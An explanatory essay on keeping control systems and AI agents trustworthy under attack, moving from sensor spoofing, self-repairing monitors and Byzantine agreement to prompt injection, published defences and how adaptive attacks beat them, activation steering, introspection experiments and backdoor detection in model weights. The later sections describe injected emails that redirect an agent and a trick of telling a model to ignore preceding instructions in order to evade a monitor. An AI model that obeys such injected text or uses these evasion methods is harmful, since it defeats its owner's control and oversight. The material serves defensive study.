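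Protection against a false sensor also depends on how the controller combines the readings. Xiao and colleagues describe a self-driving system that uses satellite navigation, a laser scanner and motion sensors, and gives more weight to whichever seems more certain at the time. When the scanner and the motion sensors are both uncertain, the system effectively relies on the satellite position alone, and an attacker who falsifies that position can control the combined result. A designer who wants protection against one false sensor has to check that the other two are good enough to outweigh it in all the conditions the car will meet.

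### Testing the readings by acting

The controller can also test the readings by acting and checking that they respond. In *watermarking*, it adds small, secret, random changes to its commands. The tank's controller might open the drain for half a second at random moments and look for the matching dips in the level. A replayed recording has its dips at the wrong times. The test uses a little water, and with a noisy gauge the dips have to be large or numerous enough to stand out.

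Watermarking doesn't work against a covert attack, because the false readings include the genuine dips. More generally, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that if undetectable interference exists in a linear system without a test signal, it also exists with one, and the attacker doesn't need to know the signal. The response to the test adds to everything else, so interference that cancels out at the sensors still does. In the divided tank, the intruder with a hose and a siphon passes any test in which the controller opens the drain, because the left level falls exactly as it should. Watermarking therefore works only if the attacker can't separate the genuine response from the rest of the reading and pass it on.

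*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) assumes instead that the attacker's equipment takes time to react. Its method applies to active sensors, which send out energy and measure what comes back, as radar does. The sensor stops sending at a random moment. The genuine signal should then die away in a known way, and anything beyond that must come from somebody else. An attacker may notice the silence and stop too, but not instantly, so the sensor can detect what the attacker sends in the meantime.

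They tested this on the kind of magnetic sensor that measures wheel speed for antilock brakes. In a simulation of a car braking on ice, a single false wheel speed had sent the car off the road. On the test bench, a detector that took 10,000 readings a second was reliable if the attacker needed at least 500 to 700 microseconds to switch off the interference. At 30,000 readings a second, 100 to 200 microseconds was enough. They also surveyed commercially available coils, and those powerful enough for such an attack took much longer than 200 microseconds to switch off.

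Working out the true wheel speed during an attack was harder and usually required an attacker who took 10 to 15 milliseconds to switch off. If the attacker took one millisecond, the car would probably detect the attack but might still be unable to determine its wheel speed. It would then need a safe way to brake without that reading.

The method assumes that the attacker can't reach the sensor's hardware or software. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the object being measured, so it would accept the reading from a wheel that somebody had physically slowed down. It could protect a tank gauge that times the echoes of sound pulses, but not a float or a thermometer, which send out no signal to switch off.

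### Copying and eavesdropping

Eavesdropping can sometimes be detected because a receiver takes a little energy from the signal it picks up. Shoukry and colleagues used this effect to protect readers for electronic entry cards. The reader produces a magnetic field, and the card identifies itself by changing that field. A second antenna placed nearby to record the card's identity also changes the field. The reader can compare the field with the expected one and stop the exchange before the card has revealed its identity.

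Reading a signal can reveal an eavesdropper only if the eavesdropper changes the signal by more than the error in the reader's model of it. A camera pointed at a control-room screen collects light that would otherwise have hit the wall, so it has no effect on the control system. Copying a file over a network does leave a trace if the server records every request, but copying a stolen backup disk adds nothing to that record.

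Xiao and colleagues found few defences aimed specifically at keeping sensor readings secret, and suggested building encryption into the sensor itself. Encryption makes a copy of the readings useless to anyone without the key, though it doesn't detect the copying. It has to be in place before the copying starts, because the owner can't encrypt readings that have already been stolen.

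## Attacks on the parts that do the protecting

To guard against a hacked controller, an engineer can add a monitor to the tank, a small program that takes over if the drain doesn't open when the level rises. But the monitor is also software, and an intruder who can alter the controller can probably alter the monitor too. The engineer could add a second monitor to check the first, then a third to check the second.

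Nothing watches the monitor at the top of this series, so an intruder can disable it without setting off an alarm. That leaves the next monitor down unwatched, so the intruder can disable that too, and continue down to the controller. A longer chain delays the intruder but doesn't change the result.

A monitor can't protect itself from attack by checking itself, because an intruder who stops the monitor also stops the self-check. Kennedy points out that the monitor's knowledge has the same problem. The monitor compares the controller's behavior with a model of its normal behavior, and that model may be wrong. Detecting the error takes a second monitor, whose own model may also be wrong.

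### Monitors that watch each other

Kennedy and Sloman (2003), in *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection*, arrange monitors in a loop rather than a chain, so that there is no unwatched monitor at the top. In the simplest version, two monitors watch the controller and each other, and if an intruder disables one, the other repairs it. Kennedy calls a monitor a *meta-level* and whatever it watches an *object-level*. These are roles, and each of the two monitors has both at once.

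The controller and both monitors have to run at the same time. If they ran in turn, starting with the controller, an intruder could keep both monitors from running by altering the controller so that it never handed over control.

Repairs, however, usually have to happen one at a time, or the monitors may undo each other's work. Kennedy suggests that the first monitor to decide on a repair should announce it and so block the others. The other monitors can evaluate the repair once it has made some progress, and interrupt it if necessary.

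### The Treasure experiments

Kennedy and Sloman tested the idea in a simple virtual world called Treasure. A vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and returns regularly to recharge. The collected treasure gradually loses value, and if the total falls below a minimum, the system "dies".

The program that drives the vehicle consists of rules such as "if there is a ditch ahead, turn". It keeps a record, or *trace*, of which rules it has recently applied. A monitor observes this trace and learns the patterns that a healthy program typically produces during each activity. In the version that Kennedy and Sloman built, each monitor had its own identical copy of the driving program and left the other's copy alone, but the monitors could inspect and change each other.

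With two monitors, training has three phases:

1. Nobody attacks anything. Each monitor learns what the driving program's trace looks like when all is well.
2. The experimenters attack only the driving program. The monitors take turns detecting and repairing the damage, and whichever is not doing the repair learns what the other's trace looks like during one.
3. The experimenters may attack any part, including the monitors. Each monitor now uses what it learned in the second phase to tell whether the other is working properly.

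The middle phase is necessary because a monitor can't learn what a proper repair looks like until it has observed one. As a shortcut, the monitors practise only on damage to the driving program, although they later have to recognise a healthy monitor repairing another monitor. Kennedy assumes that the two kinds of repair leave similar traces, which is reasonable because the same rules carry out both.

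The experimenters then injected faults. Some impaired the vehicle's perception, so that it no longer detected a nearby ditch, and others disabled the parts that detect failures and recover from them. A monitor that found a faulty part immediately replaced it with a trusted backup copy. Kennedy and Sloman report that the system recovered from certain kinds of hostile code that caused it to make wrong decisions, even when the attack had disabled some of its self-monitoring.

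A monitor in Treasure registered a failure only if the trace looked wrong and conditions in the virtual world had unexpectedly worsened. Requiring both should reduce false alarms, since an unusual trace may only mean that the vehicle is in an unusual situation. But the system then doesn't respond until an attack has started to do harm. This works in Treasure because the treasure loses value gradually, which leaves room for a repair. It would fail against a change that remained harmless until it drove the vehicle into a ditch.

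### What the loop still takes for granted

The monitors have to learn in an environment without attacks, or at least without attacks on the monitors. If an intruder is already present during training, the monitors may learn the intruder's patterns as normal. Somebody else has to guarantee that no intruder is present at the start, because the monitors can't detect one until they have learned normal behavior.

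The backup copies have to be clean too, because a monitor that restores a part from an altered copy installs the intruder's changes. The system can therefore protect all of its running parts, but only if the intruder can't reach the backups.

In a system with two monitors, when one repairs the other, the only monitor that could check the repair is the one being repaired. If each reports that the other has failed, the pair provides no way to determine which is right. An altered monitor may damage other parts as well as fail to protect them, because it has the power to modify them. Kennedy notes that hostile code in a monitor could cause rapid damage. The rule that the first monitor to decide blocks the others would help such a monitor, since it could block them by announcing a repair first.

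In a 2003 doctoral thesis, Kennedy therefore moved to three monitors, each of which watches the other two. They vote before one of them may act, so a single altered monitor can't "repair" a healthy part. This complicates training, because each monitor also has to learn what healthy voting looks like in the others. The training worked in the small virtual world, but Kennedy describes it as a significant challenge for large real systems, which would have to learn all these patterns in parallel.

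Three monitors that repair one another can still fail if an intruder disables them all before any repair is complete. Suppose a monitor takes ten seconds to detect and repair damage to another, and an intruder takes three seconds to disable each one. All three will be disabled after nine seconds, leaving nothing to restore them. An intruder with one attack that works on all three at once needs only three seconds.

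How likely that is depends on how similar the monitors are. Similar monitors are easier to train, since each can recognise the other's behaviour from its own kind of work, but they probably share the same weaknesses. Kennedy also points out that a monitor with the same knowledge and methods as another has no basis for questioning its conclusions. One remedy is for the monitors to examine different evidence. For example, one could follow the trace of rules while another compares snapshots of the program's memory.

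Kennedy also concedes that coverage will have some gaps in practice. Every part essential to survival must have a watcher, which requires the designer to know which parts are essential.

It is hard to say how much later systems have improved on this. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues reviewed 36 architectures that record their own internal processing and use the records for purposes such as diagnosing errors and repairing themselves. They found no shared standards or benchmarks, and many designers started from theories of the human mind instead of building on earlier systems.

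*VIGIL* (2025), a system for software agents, diagnoses problems from an agent's logs and behaviour without external feedback. It can also diagnose and adapt its own diagnostic tools, which should help when a tool breaks. But if an intruder alters the part that diagnoses the tools, VIGIL is in the same position as the monitor at the top of the chain.

### How many parts it takes to outvote a faulty one

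Voting works when most of the voters are sound if one reliable counter receives all the votes. But monitors with no part above them have to count the votes themselves, and a faulty monitor can then send one vote to one monitor and the opposite vote to another.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport worked out the consequences in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). One unit sends an order to all the others, which may then exchange messages about it. All the sound units must settle on the same order, and if the sender is sound, they must settle on the order it sent. A faulty unit may send anything to any other unit. Engineers call such faults *Byzantine*, after a later paper by the same three that describes Byzantine generals with traitors among them.

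With *n* units, of which up to *f* may be faulty, a method that always works exists only if

n ≥ 3f + 1.

One faulty unit therefore requires four units in all, two require seven and three require ten.

To see why three units can't cope with one faulty one, let unit A send the order "open" or "close" to units B and C, which then tell each other what they received. Suppose B has "open" from A, while C reports having received "close". There are two possible explanations:

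- C is faulty. A sent "open" to both, and C is lying about it. B must then open, because A is sound and that was its order.
- A is faulty. It sent "open" to B and "close" to C, and C is reporting this truthfully.

B receives the same messages whether A or C is faulty, so it must open in both cases. But if A is faulty, C has "close" from A and a report of "open" from B, so by the same reasoning it must close. B and C are both working correctly, yet one opens and the other closes. More rounds of messages don't help, because the faulty unit can keep sending misleading ones. This is another case of undetectable interference, with messages in place of sensor readings.

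A fourth unit, D, solves the problem. B, C and D each send the others what they received from A, and each follows the majority of the three versions it now has. If A is sound and one of the others is faulty, the two sound ones each have at least two correct copies of the order. If A is faulty, B, C and D are sound and pass on what they received, so all three have the same versions and reach the same decision.

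Three gauges were enough to identify one false gauge on the tank because a single trustworthy controller read all three. The monitors need a fourth unit because they have no such reader. An engineer who wants to use only three monitors can add a single reader, for example by wiring the drain so that it opens only when at least two of three lines carry current. A monitor then can't send different votes to different monitors. But the wiring now counts the votes, so an intruder who reaches it can control the drain without altering any monitor.

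Digital signatures also remove the limit, because they prevent a unit from misreporting what another sent. If A signs "open" for B and "close" for C, B and C can compare the signed orders, see that A is faulty and both fall back on an agreed default. C can't report receiving "close" unless A signed it. This works with three units, and in larger groups with any number of faulty ones, as long as the intruder can't forge the signatures of sound units.

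It also requires messages to arrive within a known time. Otherwise a working unit can't distinguish a unit that has stopped from one whose message is late. Cynthia Dwork, Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1988 that without a known limit on message delay, the system needs 3f + 1 units even with signatures. An intruder who can delay messages can therefore undo much of the benefit of signatures.

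A system can also need fewer units if faulty ones go silent, because a silent unit can't send conflicting messages to the others, which makes agreement much easier. *An Immune System Paradigm for the Assurance of Dependability* describes agents that each have a separate protective layer, which signals to the other agents whether its own agent is healthy or recovering. If the agent fails, the layer shuts down all its outputs and sends a permanent failure signal. To do this, the layer must still be working when the rest of the agent has failed.

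### Recovering from any state

Some systems recover without finding out what went wrong. In *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (1974), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called a system *self-stabilising* if it always returns to proper working order from any starting state.

Dijkstra's best-known example is a ring of machines that take turns. Suppose three pumps share a cable that can carry enough current for only one. Each pump stores a number from 0 to 2 and can read the number of the pump before it, with pump 3 coming before pump 1. They follow two rules:

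- Pump 1 runs when its number equals pump 3's. When it finishes, it adds one to its number, going from 2 back to 0.
- Pumps 2 and 3 run when their number differs from that of the pump before. When they finish, they copy that pump's number.

If all three numbers are 0, it is pump 1's turn. Pump 1 runs and changes its number to 1, which passes the turn to pump 2. The turn then passes to pump 3 and back to pump 1.

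If a power surge changes the numbers to 0, 2 and 1, pumps 2 and 3 both run, because each has a different number from the pump before it. If pump 2 finishes first, it copies the 0 from pump 1, and only pump 3 still has a turn. If pump 3 finishes first, it copies the 2 from pump 2, and only pump 2 still has a turn. In both cases, the pumps take turns properly from then on. Dijkstra proved that a ring of any size recovers from every combination of numbers if there are enough different numbers to choose from.

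The pumps follow the same rules before, during and after the surge. None of them has to detect it, so there is no detection delay and there are no false alarms. This is an advantage over Kennedy and Sloman's monitors, which have to recognise an attack before they can repair the damage.

However, self-stabilisation doesn't keep the system safe while it recovers. Two pumps ran at once, and the cable may have burnt out before the ring recovered. As with a slow controller, recovery must come before the deadline.

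The interference also has to stop for long enough for the system to undo the damage. Suppose the tank's controller is self-stabilising and takes two seconds to recover from any scrambling of its memory. The drain stays closed during those two seconds, while a hose adds 4 litres a second throughout. Each scrambling therefore lets in 8 litres. The open drain then lowers the level by 1 litre a second, so the tank needs eight seconds to return to its earlier level. If an intruder scrambles the memory every ten seconds, the level swings between 50 and 58 litres indefinitely. If the intruder does it every five seconds, the tank gains 5 litres each time and overflows after about 46 seconds, even though the controller recovers completely after every attack. Scrambling the memory every two seconds keeps the drain closed the whole time.

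Dijkstra's guarantee covers the numbers the pumps store but not the rules they follow. If an intruder changes pump 2's rule to "always run", the ring never recovers. Restarting the controller at fixed times from a clean copy can restore the rules as well, but only if the intruder cannot reach the copy or the timer.

### Why software cannot vouch for itself

If an intruder may have changed every part of the tank's software, including the parts that check for changes and report them, the owner cannot use the software's own report to tell whether anyone has altered it. An altered program can report that its files are unchanged and supply the same evidence as a sound one.

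Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave an example in the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into instructions that a machine can run. Thompson described a compiler altered to add a secret way in whenever it translated Unix's login program. The login program's source code contained no trace of it.

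A suspicious programmer could not fix Thompson's compiler by recompiling it from its clean source code. The programmer would have to use the old compiler, which recognised its own source code and put both tricks into the new one. Reading every line of source code on the machine would not have revealed them.

The programmer can expose such a compiler by bringing in an independent one from outside, as David A. Wheeler showed in work published from 2005 onwards. The programmer builds the suspect compiler from its source code with each of the two compilers, uses both results to compile that source code again, and compares the outputs bit by bit. A difference means that something is wrong. The independent compiler doesn't have to be perfect, but it must not contain the same trick.

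### The trusted core

Designers usually stop the regress by declaring one part, the *trusted core*, out of the intruder's reach. The rest of the protection relies on this core, which may be a chip, a locked-down region of a processor or a program in read-only memory. Kennedy and Sloman's backup copies and the wiring that counts the votes both play this role.

*CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) built a trusted core for antilock brakes. Many small processors can run programs in either a secure area or an ordinary one, and the hardware prevents programs in the ordinary area from changing anything in the secure one. The brake controller runs in the ordinary area. The secure area receives the sensor data first, stores the correct settings, checks the brake's behaviour and contains the instructions for what to do if the check fails.

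They decided against putting the whole controller into the secure area because a core with more code is harder to verify, and because a controller needs updates, which would give an intruder a way in. They also note that checking the software at startup is not enough, because an intruder may exploit a flaw while the software is running.

The core doesn't look for known attacks. It checks that the controller delivers its result on time and that the wheel's *slip* behaves as it should. Slip measures skidding, from 0 for a freely rolling wheel to 1 for a locked one, and the brakes work best at about 0.12. In a healthy system, the slip settles towards this target within limits that close in as time passes:

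target ± e^(−at),

where *a* depends on how quickly the control loop responds and how well it damps oscillations. Anything outside these limits triggers a switch to a spare controller, which has no outside connection. At first the limits are so wide that nearly any slip is acceptable, so the core can't detect an attack immediately.

Longari and colleagues simulated a car braking from 126 kilometres an hour to 18, the speed at which the system switches off. In these tests, the attacker changed the controller's target:

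| Target slip | Time to detection | Braking distance without the core | Braking distance with the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | – | 62.87 m | 62.87 m |
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 63.63 m | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 71.87 m | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 90.68 m | 63.87 m |

Under the most violent attack, the core reduced the extra distance from nearly 28 metres to one. With the core in place, the moderate attack did the most harm because it stayed within the limits for longer. An intruder who knows about the core would therefore choose a moderate attack, just as one facing the tank's noisy flow meter would choose a slow inflow. The remaining harm is small, though, and the faster version of the check takes only 27 microseconds of each 5,000-microsecond control cycle.

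The core protects against an altered controller and little else. It assumes the data arriving over the car's internal network are genuine, so false wheel speeds could mislead it. It also depends on a safe fallback. A car can usually brake with a simpler controller, but Longari and colleagues accept that a more complex machine, such as a robot that works alongside people, might have to shut down instead.

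### When the core is within reach

Shrobe and Doyle (2001), in *Active Trust Management for Autonomous Adaptive Survivable Systems (ATM's for AAss's)*, observed that the usual approach to survivable systems required a provably incorruptible core. They added that nobody had such a core and that experience suggested nobody ever would.

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, named Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. These areas are meant to keep programs and data safe even from whoever runs the server. All three attacks require physical access to the machine, but the equipment cost only about 50 dollars for Battering RAM and less than 1,000 dollars for the other two. Together, the attacks exposed data that the processors were supposed to protect and extracted secret keys. TEE.fail worked even on systems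 with newer DDR5 memory.

The stolen keys matter most for the regress. A processor of this kind uses its key to sign a statement of which software it is running, so that a remote owner can check. An attacker who has the key can sign the same statement for altered software running without protection. The owner then receives a false statement with a valid signature, and is in much the same position as if there were no core.

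Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That limit is legitimate, but the description of the environment has to state it. It may be reasonable for a server in a guarded building whose operator the owner trusts. It is much less reasonable if the owner wants protection from the operator, or if the computer is in an unattended pump house. These attacks intercept signals between the processor and separate memory chips, so they don't directly apply to a small controller with its memory on the same chip as the processor. But its owner still has to find out what the maker assumed about people who can open the cabinet.

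## What AI models can sense of tampering and hostile instructions

Suppose the tank's owner replaces the controller with an *AI agent*, a language model that can use tools. The agent reads the level gauge and the maintenance inbox, and opens the drain by sending a command. An intruder sends an email saying the drain is under repair and must stay closed until Friday, whatever the gauge shows, and then turns on a hose. The gauge is accurate, the drain works and the agent has time to act, but the tank floods if the agent follows the email.

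### Instructions and data in one stream

Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*. A language model processes a single series of tokens containing the developer's instructions, the owner's requests and the text of any email or web page that the agent opens. Developers usually put markers between these parts, but the markers are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to respect them but doesn't guarantee that it will.

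The agent therefore has no reliable sensor for where a piece of text came from. If the owner could have sent the same email, the agent can't detect from the words alone that an intruder wrote it, so for the agent this is undetectable interference. The software around the model often has information about the email's origin, because it fetched the email. But once the software pastes everything into one prompt, the model receives that information only as more text to weigh, if at all.

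The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection can ever be fully mitigated. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by David C, one of the centre's technical directors, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token from the earlier ones. David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool where the owner can't tolerate the remaining risk.

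OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported reducing the success rate of attacks on its browser agent to about 1 per cent in its own tests, which it said was still a meaningful risk.

### Twelve published defences

Many published defences looked much better than this, with attack success rates near zero. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve of them in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model.

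The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or automatic attacks that were not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which a program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive automatic attacks |
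|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
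| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again on a different task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed from one defence to another. The tests also assumed a strong attacker with plenty of computing power, who in some cases could see the detector's suspicion score for each attempt. Human testers with less information still succeeded in every scenario they tried. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automatic search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and the human testers as a group succeeded 100 per cent of the time.

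Many successful attacks contained nothing that looked hostile. One that got past the Protect AI detector was a note saying that, under a new company policy, anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to log the change by deleting a certain temporary file. A detector strict enough to block this note would also block a lot of ordinary office email. The tank's flow meter involved the same trade-off, but here collecting more readings doesn't help if the hostile text looks just like legitimate text.

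MELON works like the watermarking test for sensors. It runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the files. If both runs take the same action, the untrusted text probably caused it. The attackers evaded this test by adding an order to ignore the preceding instructions when writing a summary. The injected text then took effect only in the normal run, much as a covert attacker lets the genuine response to a test signal through.

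The twelve failures show that blocking most attacks on a fixed list is weak evidence that a defence will stop an opponent who can keep trying. They don't prove that every future defence will fail, and newer models may resist these particular attacks. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Restricting what untrusted text can trigger

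The alternative is to accept that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model and to limit what the model can then do. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software and passes on a rule from a discussion between two programmers: while a model processes someone's text, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger has no right to operate the tank's drain, so an agent reading a stranger's email would have no access to the drain.

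The rule makes agents less useful because much of their purpose is to read other people's text. The programmer who proposed it admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, measured how a less drastic design, called CaMeL, affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts items such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each item came from, and checks each action against a set of rules. On AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents, the system completed 77 per cent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared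 with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

Suppose the tank's owner asks the agent to check the gauge every minute, open the drain if the level rises and summarise the inbox on Fridays. The intruder's email could then put a false statement into Friday's summary but couldn't keep the drain closed. The guarantee covers only the agent's actions, so a person who believes the summary might still close the drain by hand. The software also can't keep untrusted text separate from the agent's actions if the owner asks the agent to do whatever the maintenance contractor's emails say, because that text then has to determine the actions.

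### Injecting a concept into a model's activity

Someone with access to the computer that runs a model can interfere with the model without writing any text. As the model processes tokens, each layer produces lists of numbers, called *activations*, which the next layer uses. Changing these numbers changes the model's behaviour. Researchers do this in safety tests, where they call it *steering*, and an intruder on the server could do the same.

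Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked whether models can tell. The study, which Anthropic first released in 2025, began by finding a pattern for each of 50 randomly chosen words. To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The experiment then added this pattern to the activations in one layer:

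new activations = old activations + α × pattern,

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked the model whether it detected one and what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the concept, and did so before the concept had appeared in its answer, because it could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With no injection, none of the standard Claude models raised a false alarm in 100 trials.

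As a control, Lindsey injected the same patterns before unrelated questions whose answer was no. Opus 4.1 didn't say yes more often, which ruled out the explanation that injection simply makes the model say yes.

This ability is a weak sensor for self-protection. Under the most favourable settings, the model missed four out of five injections, even though the prompt had told it what to look for. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested that it had detected the injection. Strong injections often left the model too confused to report anything sensible.

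Finding no false alarms in 100 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. At that upper rate, a model that checked itself once for each of 10,000 requests a day would raise about 300 false alarms daily.

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how an intruder could defeat the check. The experimenters put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When they also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as its own. The model was evidently comparing its output with a record of its earlier activity, and the experimenters had falsified both, as a covert attacker could.

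### Detecting that something is odd

Researchers have since repeated the injection test on models whose weights anyone can download. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two very large models, from the Qwen and Llama families, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4 to 54 per cent of coherent trials and Llama in 4 to 32 per cent. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

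The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. Three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Detection alone is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm.

But injecting a concept can also make a model say yes to unrelated questions. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen with an injected concept said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about the injection, so the signal wasn't entirely a bias towards yes. In a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, the signal was nearly all bias. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injection pushed the model towards yes just as strongly when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

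Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that Lindsey's test can't distinguish a model that detects changed activations from one that notices anything unusual. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. The models that had done well on the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could choose between "manipulated text", "manipulated activations" and "neither", they couldn't reliably separate the two kinds of manipulation.

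For self-protection, the objection matters most when the agent has to choose a response. An agent that receives a manipulative email should ignore it, but one with altered activations should probably stop and hand over to something else. An alarm for anything odd would also go off whenever an honest user made a strange request.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made the test stricter. They listed ten tokens and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to say which token they had changed, or answer "none". Three small models picked the right token in 44 to 66 per cent of injected trials, where guessing among the ten would give 10 per cent, so a general bias towards yes can't explain the result. However, the models also named a token in 11 to 37 per cent of trials without an injection. The detection rates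 are also inflated because the study used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in an earlier round.

The experimenters also traced the reports to particular parts of the network. In each model, 32 *attention heads* (3 to 4 per cent of the total) strongly influenced whether the model reported a change at all. Attention heads are components that carry information from one token to another. When the experimenters reset these heads' outputs to their undisturbed values, the model answered "none" more often, although the injection was still there. An intruder who can alter activations could try the same, so the detector is as exposed to tampering as the monitor at the top of the chain.

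### Training a better detector

The ability to detect injections seems to come from the later stages of training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested a version of the model Gemma trained only to predict text. This version reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials with one and 42 per cent of trials without, so its reports did not indicate whether an injection had occurred. After further training to prefer some answers to others, models reported fewer injections but almost never raised a false alarm.

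The same study suggests that models detect more than they report. Training teaches them to refuse certain requests and, apparently, to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the part of the activations associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 11 to 64 per cent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7 per cent. Adding and training one small component raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts absent from its training data, without increasing false alarms.

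Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect injected concepts. The best detected 95.5 per cent of injections of new concepts, with no false alarms on undisturbed inputs. But the training had produced a detector for one kind of pattern. When Rivera and Africa calculated the patterns by methods that gave very different directions, one model detected between 1 and 9 per cent of them. An intruder who knows the training method can look for a pattern that the detector misses.

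Learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. Rivera and Africa used steering to push models towards wrong answers to factual questions. For one Qwen model, this worked 21 per cent of the time on an ordinary version and 35 per cent on the version trained to detect steering. All five models in this test became easier to steer after the training. Under strong steering, the ordinary versions often produced gibberish, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

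The training had added a sensor to the feedback loop without connecting it to an actuator. A program outside the model could supply the connection by stopping the agent whenever the model reported tampering. The training also had side effects. Even without steering, the trained Qwen model complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests, up from 1 per cent. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 83 to 13 per cent, although slightly weakening the added training recovered some of this loss without reducing detection.

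### Changes to a model's own words

An intruder can also alter what a model has already written. A model reads its earlier output before producing each new token, so a changed word affects everything that follows. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", while the model was still writing. The test covered 19 downloadable models, with about 10,000 trials each.

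After the swaps, the next words became harder for every model to predict, so the change affected its calculations. Between 62 and 97 per cent of each model's answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Depending on the model, 1 to 46 per cent of answers mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than one in a thousand said that it had replaced another word. Models that commented usually attributed it to a typing error, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question.

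Cetoli didn't tell the models to look for tampering, and the test didn't include the largest commercial models. But asking directly doesn't help much. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* The models detected changes to their own reasoning with only very modest accuracy, and did about as well at detecting changes to other models' reasoning. They seem to have judged whether the text looked odd, as any reader could, without a private record of what they had written.

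### Copying and retraining the weights

All these experiments change something while a model is running. They don't test what happens when someone copies or retrains its *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

Copying a model's weights doesn't change them, so the model can't detect the copying through introspection, just as the tank's gauge can't show that somebody has copied the records.

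Retraining changes the model's activity, but it also changes the parts of the network that would have to detect the change. A model doesn't normally have its old weights available for comparison, so its only baseline is its new behaviour. It may find indirect evidence, such as a document describing how it used to answer, but whoever retrains it can also train it to deny that anything has changed.

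Tampering is easier to detect from outside the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) subtracts a model's original weights from its retrained ones and uses the largest differences to monitor the retrained model's behaviour. The method was tested on models with a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that somebody has trained a model to show in response to a trigger. It detected a median of 100 per cent of trigger uses, with few false alarms, but it needs a trustworthy copy of the original weights.

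Without such a copy, the task is harder. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave an AI model called Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, without letting it run them, and asked which was suspicious. Astra picked out a model poisoned during its original training in all 10 attempts, but it picked out one poisoned by later retraining in only 7, compared with about 5 expected from guessing.

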